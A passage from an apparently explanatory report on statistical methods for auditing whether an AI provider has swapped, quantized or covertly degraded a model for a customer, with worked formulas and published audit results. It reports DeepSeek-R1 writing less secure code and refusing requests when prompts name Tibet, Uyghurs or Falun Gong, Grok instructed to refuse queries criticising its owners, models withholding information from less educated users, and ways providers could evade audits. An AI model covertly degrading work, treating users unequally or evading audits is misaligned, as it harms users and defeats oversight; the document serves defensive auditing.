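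Before it starts, the firm should read the provider's terms on multiple accounts, shared access and automated use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict automated use of chat websites, even for research. Opening an account under a false identity adds another risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes studies of social media platforms in which researchers hid that their accounts were fake so that the platforms would treat them normally. A partner that uses its real name avoids this deception, but the firm still needs to check that the partner's terms allow it to send test requests for someone else. The firm also can't give client documents to a partner without permission, so the comparison must use canaries that contain no confidential data.

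### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the firm sends one set of contracts from its own account and a different set from the partner's. It wants a 5 percent false-alarm rate, counting differences in either direction, and 80 percent power. If the true pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, each group needs about this many answers:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.8416 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

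The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.8416 from the power. The firm needs about 199 answers per group to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent, and about 3,841 to detect a fall from 90 to 88 percent. The second drop is a fifth as large but requires roughly 20 times as many answers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If a lawyer takes five minutes to mark each answer, marking both groups takes about 33 hours for the larger drop and 640 for the smaller one.

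A grading model would save most of that time, but its mistakes make the measured difference smaller. Suppose it fails 9 percent of good answers and passes 9 percent of bad ones. A fall from 90 to 80 percent then shows up as a fall from 82.8 to 74.6 percent, and the firm needs about 391 answers per group instead of 199. Grading errors are less of a problem for questions with a fixed set of answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues checked 1,280 mostly multiple-choice answers by hand and agreed with the software's reading of 98.7 percent of them.

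Pairing can reduce the sample further. If both accounts send the same contracts, a contract that both pass or both fail doesn't help to tell the accounts apart. Only the contracts with different results matter. Let *b* be the share that pass from the partner's account but fail from the firm's, and *c* the share that do the reverse. The fall in the pass rate is *b* − *c*, and the firm needs about this many pairs:

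[1.96 √(*b* + *c*) + 0.8416 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes 92 pairs if *b* is 11 percent and *c* is 1 percent. If *b* is 3 percent and *c* is 1 percent, detecting a fall from 90 to 88 percent takes 783 pairs, about a fifth of the 3,841 answers per group that the unpaired test requires. The saving depends on how consistently the model handles each contract. If the two accounts' results on the same contract were independent, detecting the larger drop would take 202 pairs, slightly more than the number of answers per group needed without pairing.

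Pairing helps a great deal on ordinary benchmark questions because models answer them consistently. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the same question through an API twice, one answer was right and the other wrong only about 3 percent of the time. Long contract reviews probably vary more. The firm can measure how much by sending 50 contracts twice from its own account and counting how many results change.

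Suppose the firm then tests 200 merger agreements from both accounts. Twenty-four pass only from the partner's account, eight pass only from the firm's, and the other 168 give the same result from both. If the accounts got the same service, each of the 32 differing results would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7 percent of the time, so the firm has good evidence that the accounts differ.

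Estimating the interaction takes more data because it combines the noise from all four groups. If the model passes 80 percent of the firm's original tasks and 90 percent of those in the other three groups, the firm needs about 340 independent answers per group, or 1,360 in all. Pairing helps here too. The firm could start with the original merger agreements on both accounts and add the neutralised versions only if a difference appears. It should then confirm the result on canaries it hasn't used, because otherwise a chance difference that prompted the second test would also count towards the interaction.

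### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of how changing a prompt's content affects a model's work. The security company wrote 50 programming tasks in ten categories, such as cryptography and databases, and varied the instructions before each task. The plain version told the model only that it was a coding assistant. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these details were relevant to the programming.

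With 121 versions of the instructions and five runs of each, every model answered 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person at CrowdStrike independently scored 85 of the answers, and the grading model agreed with that person about whether the code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases with the plain instructions. With instructions that described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2 percent. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, although its visible reasoning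 often included a detailed plan for the task.

Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. If the plain version did too, and the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. That is weak evidence when the result is picked from many, because comparing 120 versions with the plain one would produce about six gaps significant at the 5 percent level even if none of the versions had an effect. CrowdStrike reports significant differences without naming its test or saying whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It also says the worst results cluster around subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. If they do, its case is stronger, because chance wouldn't produce that pattern.

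CrowdStrike's follow-up test was less well matched. It compared a request for a complete website for a Uyghur group with one for a football fan club. The Uyghur site left its administration page open to anyone and had severe flaws in every repetition, while the football site's flaws were much milder. But the Uyghur prompt was complex and contained many trigger words, so the test can't show which detail made the difference.

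One attempt to reproduce the main result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes running two of the trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence, because with 100 answers per group a test would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent only about 28 percent of the time. A further test used 282 samples from an established security benchmark and a program that scans code for flaws instead of a grading model, and it also found no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. The tasks or graders must also have differed considerably from CrowdStrike's, because the model's code in gersonkroiz's tests was vulnerable about 85 percent of the time even without a trigger phrase, which left little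 room for a trigger to raise the rate.

Even if CrowdStrike is right, its test doesn't show that a provider altered a service. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's own app or API, so the effect came from the model, and anyone who ran the same weights with the same prompts should see it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes.

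Providers can also produce a content effect through their own instructions. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a statement by xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, about a change to Grok's hidden instructions. The change made Grok refuse queries that brought up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A customer who varied only the content might not be able to tell a rule in the instructions from a bias in the weights.

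### Tests that varied the user or the account

Several studies change who the user appears to be, but most do it in the text of the request. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. All the models it tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. In the two-by-two design, these differences are content effects, because the model reads the user's description as part of the request. They show that a model can treat customers unequally even when the provider's routing has no rule to do so. If the law firm's documents mention its name or its clients, the model could respond to those names too.

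Wang, Ho and Koyejo used real accounts, but each had its own history, so the study couldn't separate personalisation from any other difference between accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran a more controlled test as a check on their main results. For each system, they used three accounts with the same subscription tier and settings, and tested them at about the same times. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions about social bias three times on each account, through the chat website.

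Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.2, 84.0 and 82.8 percent on its three accounts, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were even closer. ChatGPT scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. Chance alone would produce differences as large as ChatGPT's about 8 percent of the time, so the team didn't count them as significant. A test like this, with about 600 independent answers per account, has 80 percent power to detect a difference between 92 and 87 percent on two accounts and would often miss a smaller one. Since all the accounts answered the same questions, a paired analysis would probably have been more sensitive. ChatGPT's 3-point gap would also have been worth testing again.

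The test makes large accidental differences between those accounts unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a rule aimed at one customer, because all the accounts were new, belonged to the same researchers and used the same network. It also covered chat websites rather than the API that business software uses. No published test appears to have compared a business customer's API account with an unconnected one on the customer's own kind of work.

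## Comparing the same model on another host or a local copy

When the law firm's provider does worse on merger agreements than on machinery contracts, merger agreements may just be harder for the model. The firm could test this by sending the same agreements to the same model on another host or to a local copy. If the model finds the clauses there but misses them at the firm's provider, the difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the misses. This test works even if the provider has applied a trigger rule since the firm's first day, because the firm doesn't need results from before the rule was applied.

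### Choosing a reference

If a developer publishes its model's weights, the firm can run a copy on its own or rented machines. The provider's routing, filters and hidden instructions don't affect that copy. The firm has to match the model version, the temperature and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. Size can also be an obstacle. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that most people who wanted to use it had to go through a hosting company.

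A second hosting company is easier to use than a local copy, but it can have its own faults. If the two hosts' outputs differ, the firm can't tell which host changed, though a third host could help to identify it. Two hosts can also share a fault if they run the same serving software or quantize the weights in the same way. If one of them is a reseller that forwards requests to the other, the firm is testing a single host twice.

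Developers of closed models keep the weights private but may sell the model through several clouds. These routes can be partly independent. For example, Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 mostly did not affect Amazon's and Google's clouds. But the developer still supplies the weights and may supply the filters. A reseller that forwards requests to the developer under its own account is even less independent. However, the developer might not know which customer sent a forwarded request, so a rule tied to the law firm's account might not apply.

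All these references should have the same weights as the provider's model, so a rule trained into the weights would affect all of them. Suppose training had made the model more likely to miss clauses in contracts that name a certain client. The firm's local copy would miss the same clauses as the provider's, and the comparison would show no difference. Nor would the comparison detect an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1. To look for such a rule, the firm would have to compare the model with a different one.

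| Reference | What it shares with the provider's service | What a comparison could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy of open weights | The weights | Rules or faults in routing, filters and hidden instructions; quantization | A rule in the weights |
| Second host of open weights | The weights, and perhaps the serving software or hardware | A change at only one of the hosts | A rule in the weights, or a fault both hosts share |
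| Another cloud with the same closed model | The weights, and perhaps the developer's filters and instructions | A change in only one cloud's systems | Anything the developer applies everywhere |
| Reseller that forwards requests to the developer | Almost everything except the account | A rule tied to the firm's account, or the reseller's own changes | A rule the developer bases on content alone |

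### Maximum mean discrepancy

The firm can't compare two hosts by sending one request to each, because even identical models can give different answers. Gao and colleagues therefore define model equality testing as testing whether an endpoint's answers to a given set of prompts follow the same probability distribution as the reference's. Their preferred test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much less alike answers from different sources are than answers from the same source.

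The firm sends each prompt several times to the provider and several times to the reference. It then takes every pair of answers to the same prompt and measures how similar they are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. The estimate is:

average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two hosted answers − 2 × average similarity of one reference answer and one hosted answer

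Suppose the firm asks where a contract sets out its penalty. The local copy answers "Clause four", "Clause four" and "Clause nine", while the hosted model answers "Section nine", "Section nine" and "Clause nine". Treat each word as one token. Within each group, one pair of answers matches in both positions and the other two pairs match in one, so the average similarity is 4/3. Between the groups, the nine possible pairs have six matching positions in total, an average of 2/3. The estimate is then:

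4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

If both groups came from the same distribution, the estimate would be zero on average. The permutation test described earlier turns the estimate into a p-value. There are 20 ways to split these six answers into two labelled groups of three, and four of them give an estimate at least this large, so the p-value is 20 percent. Six answers are too few to justify an alarm, even though the two groups look quite different.

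Counting matches position by position can exaggerate trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model on Hugging Face's hosted service, MMD flagged it in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the team restored the space, MMD flagged the model in only 21 percent of trials.

The firm can choose a different measure of similarity, such as only whether a review lists every costly clause. The test then compares pass rates. Harmless changes in wording would no longer raise an alarm, but the test would also miss any change that left the pass rate the same.

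### The rank-based uniformity test

The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu et al., ICLR 2026) sends each prompt to the hosted model only once, so the provider never sees a repeated prompt. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times, and the test ranks the hosted answer among those 100.

The test orders the answers by a score based on the local copy's probabilities. At every position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so answers with less likely tokens score higher. For example, an answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 0.693 + 0)/4, or about 0.17.

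Suppose 70 of the 100 local answers score lower than the hosted answer and 10 have the same score. The test draws a random number between 0 and 1 to break the tie. If it draws 0.4, the hosted answer's position is (70 + 0.4 × 10)/100, or 0.74. If the provider runs the same model as the local copy, positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many prompts. A different model will usually make them cluster.

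The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the spread is. It sorts the positions from *n* prompts, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible value, 0.02. Positions of 0.70, 0.74, 0.90 and 0.96 give 0.57, which a genuine copy would reach less than 5 percent of the time. Here, the hosted answers contain tokens that are less likely than those the local copy normally uses.

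This method requires the reference model's token probabilities as well as its text. The firm would send 100 requests to the provider but generate 10,000 answers locally.

### How small a change the tests detect

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, models continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia ten times each. With those 250 continuations, MMD had a median power of 77.4 percent against changes such as quantization and watermarking (adding a statistical pattern to text so that the provider can recognise it later). The test always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent.

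Cai and colleagues got much worse results. MMD could barely distinguish the smaller models from quantized versions of themselves. When a provider sent only 20 percent of requests to a substitute, the test did about as well as chance. Asking the model to identify itself didn't solve the problem, because the answer doesn't reliably reveal its size, version or level of quantization.

Ordinary variation between hosts complicates more exact comparisons. Cai and colleagues found that the same model's temperature-zero answers and log-probabilities could differ from one host to another. This is less of a problem for log-probability tracking because it compares an endpoint with its own earlier results, but a customer comparing two hosts has to allow for differences in their hardware and software.

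Zhu and colleagues ran MMD and their own test on the same substitutions, with 100 hosted requests per audit. They used prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and limited answers to 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests sent to the altered model from 0 to 100 percent, and the table gives each test's average power over that range.

| Altered model | Average power, rank-based test | Average power, MMD |
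|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, quantized to 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, quantized to 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, quantized to 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, quantized to 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, quantized to 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, quantized to 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden instruction to ignore its restrictions | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

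Both tests have a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so an average power of 4.9 percent means the test detected nothing. The hidden instructions were easy to detect because they changed the answers much more than quantization did. The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation within the first pass through 500 training examples.

Differences in setup may partly explain why these results differ from Gao and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues gave MMD fewer requests, used a lower temperature and compared characters instead of tokens, which Gao and colleagues had found reduced MMD's power. Results also depend on the prompts. The rank-based test's average power against 4-bit Gemma fell from 39.2 to 13.6 percent when the prompts were programming tasks.

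The law firm therefore shouldn't assume that a published power figure applies to contract reviews. With a local copy, it can measure the power itself by quantizing the copy, or adding an instruction to keep reviews brief, and counting how often the test detects the change on the firm's own contracts.

A firm should also compare two unaltered copies. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia processor and tested whether the answers differed. MMD raised an alarm in 8 to 14 percent of trials and the rank-based test in 6 to 9 percent, although the target was 5 percent. The hardware may have caused some of the extra alarms, so a firm whose machines differ from the provider's should set a stricter threshold.

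In the latest version of their abstract, Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted hardware, which a later section covers. That conclusion seems fair for 8-bit quantization and for providers that rarely substitute models, but it's too pessimistic about complete swaps, which the newer tests detect cheaply and almost every time.

### Audits of live endpoints

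In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied MMD to 31 endpoints for four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's would have. The test couldn't identify whether a provider had quantized the weights, watermarked the answers or set up the software incorrectly. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about those providers' current services, but they showed that customers could run such audits.

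Zhu and colleagues later tested Llama 3.2 3B at two hosting companies, Nebius and Novita. The rank-based test flagged Nebius in 96 percent of trials and Novita in 99 percent, and MMD gave similar results. For Gemma 2 9B on Nebius, the rank-based test flagged 31 percent of trials and MMD flagged 43 percent, so the team didn't count the difference as significant. The same host can therefore serve one model much more faithfully than another, so the firm has to test the model it uses.

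Shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of well-known models, produced worse results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 of them. It tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints in all, with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a few set questions. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8 percent) failed the identity check. One reseller that claimed to sell GPT-5 served GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

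Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also used MMD to compare some of the resellers' answers with those of the official models on four sets of test questions. The results broadly agreed with LLMmap's, but they warn that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is faithfully serving the official model, because the test covers only the answers it compares.

### The 2026 relay audit

A cheaper test uses questions with only a few possible answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, services that resell access to many models. When someone asks a language model to pick a number, letter or colour at random, it tends to favour some options, and the favourites vary between models. The team asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the 250 answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint.

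For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often each option appears in the two sets and gives a p-value. The method then combines the five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅:

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)]

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

A very small p-value adds a very large number to *T*, so four unhelpful questions don't hide the evidence from one revealing question. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give *T* = 63.5 and a combined p-value of about 0.005.

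The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each one for every other, for a total of 240 substitutions. They repeated each audit 1,000 times. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, and even there the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. Auditing one of those four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-off 6 to 96 cents for the stored answers.

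The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. In simulations where half of them did, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 with 2,500. But the calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to go to the substitute, which is not true when a rule targets merger agreements. A relay could also recognise five fixed questions and send them to the genuine model, a problem that Miao and colleagues leave to future work.

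Changes in settings can also cause alarms when the model is genuine. The test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31 percent of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. It flagged DeepSeek's Flash model in at least 99 percent of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. A customer can therefore conclude from an alarm that the service differs from the reference, but not that the relay has swapped the model.

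### Tool choices and hidden system prompts

Many models can call tools, such as programs that send email or add events to a calendar. AgentProv, a test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, compares which tools a model chooses. A typical prompt asks the model to schedule a team meeting and offers four tools with the same description but different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". The test changes the order of the tools each time and records which one the model calls. It works even if the provider returns the tool call but no text.

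AgentProv uses 20 such prompts and sends each one 50 times. For each prompt, it compares how often the reference and the hosted model chose each tool. If the reference chooses "create_event" 80 percent of the time and "schedule_meeting" 20 percent, while the hosted model splits evenly, that prompt adds (0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.5)², or 0.18, to the total, before a constant scaling factor. It adds up the results for all 20 prompts and uses a permutation test to check whether the total is unusually large. This is another form of MMD, in which two answers count as similar only if they choose the same tool.

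AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. Gao and colleagues' test had the same results. The rank-based test also distinguished every pair, but it wrongly flagged two models as different from themselves, about as many as expected from its 5 percent false-alarm rate.

The methods differed much more when the researchers added system prompts. Without changing the weights of five open-weight models, they added one of three messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Any alarm in these 15 comparisons would therefore be a false sign that the provider had swapped the model. Gao and colleagues' test raised ten false alarms, the rank-based test raised eight and AgentProv raised only one. Adding a single space made Gao and colleagues' test flag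 three of the five models.

Text tests react to even a short addition because it can change the probabilities of the model's words. The choice between equivalent tools seems to depend more on training, so a short addition rarely changes it, but longer instructions about tools still can. Adding a set of rules for calling tools caused AgentProv to wrongly flag two of six models, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged four and the rank-based test all six.

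To see how common such additions are, Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter with counts they calculated themselves. On 44 percent of the endpoints, the counts didn't match the model's official chat template. Some counts were too low and others varied between identical requests, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden system prompt. Only nine endpoints consistently reported extra tokens. Five of those added a single token, which might be a formatting quirk, and the largest addition was 25 tokens.

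The team then ran all three tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints, five of which had extra tokens. Gao and colleagues' test flagged eight, the rank-based test flagged seven, and AgentProv flagged two, including the one with 25 extra tokens. The researchers think hidden prompts could explain much of the disagreement, but they couldn't see what the providers were running. The methods also disagreed about some endpoints with no extra tokens, so some of the alarms from the text tests may have been correct.

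Whether those alarms are false depends on what the customer wants to know. An alarm set off by a hidden prompt is false if the customer is testing for a swapped model, but correct if the customer is testing for any change to the service. The law firm cares about both. A hidden instruction to keep contract reviews brief might not affect how the model chooses calendar tools, so AgentProv could pass an endpoint whose reviews omit important clauses. The firm could use AgentProv to check which model is running and a text test to check whether its answers have changed. If only the text test raises an alarm, an added instruction is a more likely explanation than a different model, although 4-bit quantization produced the same pattern for one of the two models in a smaller test.

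A provider can also evade AgentProv by sending some requests to the genuine model. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, the test no longer caught the substitution once half the requests went to GPT-4o. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, sending 40 percent of requests to the genuine model was enough to avoid detection. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices passed on the prompts used in its training but failed on new ones, which is a good reason for customers to keep their test prompts private and replace them regularly.

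### Testing with the customer's own prompts

Most of these experiments change the model for every request, or for a random share of them. Their tests use Wikipedia extracts, random numbers and calendar tools, which wouldn't trigger a rule about one firm's merger agreements. An endpoint could therefore pass every published test and still give that firm weaker reviews of its agreements.

General prompts help detect changes to the weights that affect every request. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, and after only 42 training steps, a statistical test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia extracts more than half the time.

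To catch a rule about mergers, the firm has to run the comparison on its own kind of work. It could send 25 of the merger canaries described in the previous section ten times each from its usual account, then send the same requests to the local copy. If each agreement has 20,000 tokens, the hosted requests contain five million input tokens. At the September 2026 prices that Miao and colleagues list, that would cost about $0.15 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and $2.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, excluding output. The firm should ask about one clause at a time, because a full review could begin with the same 50 words whether or not it later misses something.

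A customer that has compared answers about merger contracts should run the same comparison on leases. If the provider's answers differ from the local copy's on both kinds of contract, the likely causes include quantization, a different chat template and a general system prompt. If only the merger answers differ, a rule triggered by the contracts' content becomes more likely, though quantization might also affect answers about long or difficult documents more.

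A statistical difference in wording doesn't prove the reviews are worse, so the firm's lawyers still need to mark some of them. They can use the paired comparison from the previous section, with the local copy in place of the partner's account. If the local copy passes clearly more of the merger canaries, the firm knows the model can do better on these agreements, which it couldn't learn from the provider's answers alone.

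Even the firm's own prompts can miss a targeted change. Canaries with invented names may not trigger a rule about one client, and a rule that affects only a few canaries may not show up in the overall result. The firm can reduce this risk by testing important clients and types of deal separately, with a stricter threshold for each test.

For most closed models, the firm can't make this comparison because the developer doesn't release the weights. Miao and colleagues avoided the problem by using the developer's official API as the reference for most of their models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did the same when they compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service, and all nine matched. This approach can expose a dishonest reseller, but it doesn't help a firm that suspects the developer, because the official API is then the service it wants to check. The model on a second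 cloud might lack the change, but without a trusted copy, the firm couldn't show that either service was running the model the developer had promised.

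## Comparing other vendors' models and using fallback routing

Customers of a closed model can rarely get a trusted copy of it, but they can compare it with another vendor's model. If a law firm sees vendor A's contract reviews get worse while vendor B's hold steady, it has evidence that A's answers alone couldn't provide. The firm may already have a second model, because many companies set up their software to switch to one when the first fails.

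### Disagreement at a single moment

Vendor A's model may miss a penalty clause that vendor B's model finds, even if nothing has changed at A. B's model may be better at contracts. A's developer may have trained its model to give shorter answers, or A's model may not classify a rarely applied penalty as costly. Policies also differ, so one vendor's model might refuse to review a contract for weapons parts while the other accepts it.

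Collecting more answers wouldn't remove such differences. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge answers to questions about documents. Gemini and Claude disagreed on 22.1 percent of the judgments, and the paper attributes the disagreement among all three models to consistent differences in strictness.

Comparing the wording of answers doesn't help much either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how similar models' explanations were on a statistics exam, with 1 meaning the same mix of words. Pairs of models from the same developer averaged 0.509, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.481. A firm that tracked only word overlap might not notice if one vendor's model replaced another's.

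### What a history adds

The firm can learn more by marking both vendors' answers in March and again in September. Suppose A's success rate falls from 92 to 85 percent, while B's falls from 90 to 89 percent. A has then lost 6 percentage points relative to B:

(92 − 85) − (90 − 89) = 6

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. B's small fall is an estimate of how much A would have fallen anyway, for example because the September contracts were harder or the lawyers marked more strictly.

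If each of the four success rates comes from 500 independent answers, the standard error of the result is:

√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11)/500] ≈ 0.028

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so A's relative loss could be trivial or severe. A test of this size would detect a true 6-point loss only about 58 percent of the time, and the firm would need about 850 answers per group to raise that to 80 percent.

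Reusing the same 500 contracts would narrow the interval. Suppose 9 percent of them go from pass to fail at A and 2 percent go from fail to pass, while the figures at B are 3 and 2 percent. If the changes at the two vendors are unrelated, the interval becomes about 2.5 to 9.5 points.

The result supports the claim that A changed relative to B on these tasks. It doesn't show whether the change was deliberate, since a server fault could produce the same figures, or whether it targeted the firm, since every other customer may have had the same loss. To test for targeting, the firm would still need the comparison between accounts described earlier.

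Several different histories can also produce the same relative loss. The table gives success rates in percent and the loss in percentage points.

| What happened between March and September | A, March | A, September | B, March | B, September | A's loss relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A got worse | 92 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 6 |
| The contracts got harder, but B improved enough to offset most of the effect | 92 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 6 |
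| A was already giving the firm weaker answers in March | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Both vendors got worse | 92 | 85 | 90 | 83 | 0 |

If A's change was there from the start, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the gap between the vendors' scores stays the same, and the firm would probably assume that B has the better model. If both vendors adopt a similar restriction, their scores fall together. The firm could wrongly conclude that the contracts had become harder, unless it had reused the same contracts and marking rules.

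B could realistically improve, as in the second row. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with chains of exceptions, then repeated some of its tests six weeks later with the same prompts and software. Several of the original results did not replicate. One of GPT-5.4's failures had disappeared, and the model got all 74 cases in that set right. If B improved like that between March and September, A would look worse by comparison even if it had not changed.

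The firm can reduce this risk by pinning B's model to a dated snapshot, adding a third vendor, or running a model with published weights on its own machines. For this purpose, the self-hosted model doesn't have to match A's or be as good, as long as it and its settings stay the same.

LiveNerf, a public tracker, uses a similar design. According to a post on techtrenches.dev, it runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code, with another model as a control. On 24 October 2026, a departing member of the Claude Code team asked online whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". LiveNerf had found no change up to 23 October, but it had no result yet for the period that included his message. It also fixes the model's effort setting, so it would have missed a change like the one in March 2026, when Claude Code's default effort was lowered.

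### How often vendors share mistakes

Models from different vendors often make the same mistakes, so agreement between A and B does not prove that an answer is right, though checking for agreement takes less work than marking the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

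Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimated the expected agreement for each pair from its error rates and from how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. Their score is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

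A κ of 0 means two models share no more errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, κ averaged about 0.14 both for the pairs whose ordinary answers were closest in meaning and for those whose answers were furthest apart. A measure based on file compression, which relies on texts with similar patterns compressing better together, separated the pairs better. Average κ was 0.086 for pairs whose answers had the least in common by this measure and 0.167 for those with the most. These averages show a real but fairly modest excess of shared errors.

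In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 graduate-level science questions. They chose the same wrong option on ten of those 15 (67 percent), compared with the 31 percent expected from each model's answering habits. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7 the match was 6 out of 12, which could be chance. These samples are very small, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

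Errors in marking can make models look more alike than they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the main models of six developers 41 questions about financial documents, which is closer to the law firm's work. The average correlation between pairs of models' results was 0.43, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both always fail on the same questions. But the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. After a provisional rescoring, the correlation fell to 0.21, which is still positive. Sánchez warns against treating either figure as the size of the effect.

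The choice of test cases matters too. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases that doctors had chosen as likely to mislead such systems. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and most chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. But two systems got the same pass-or-fail result on 74.4 percent of cases on average, not much more than the 66.8 percent expected if their failures had been independent.

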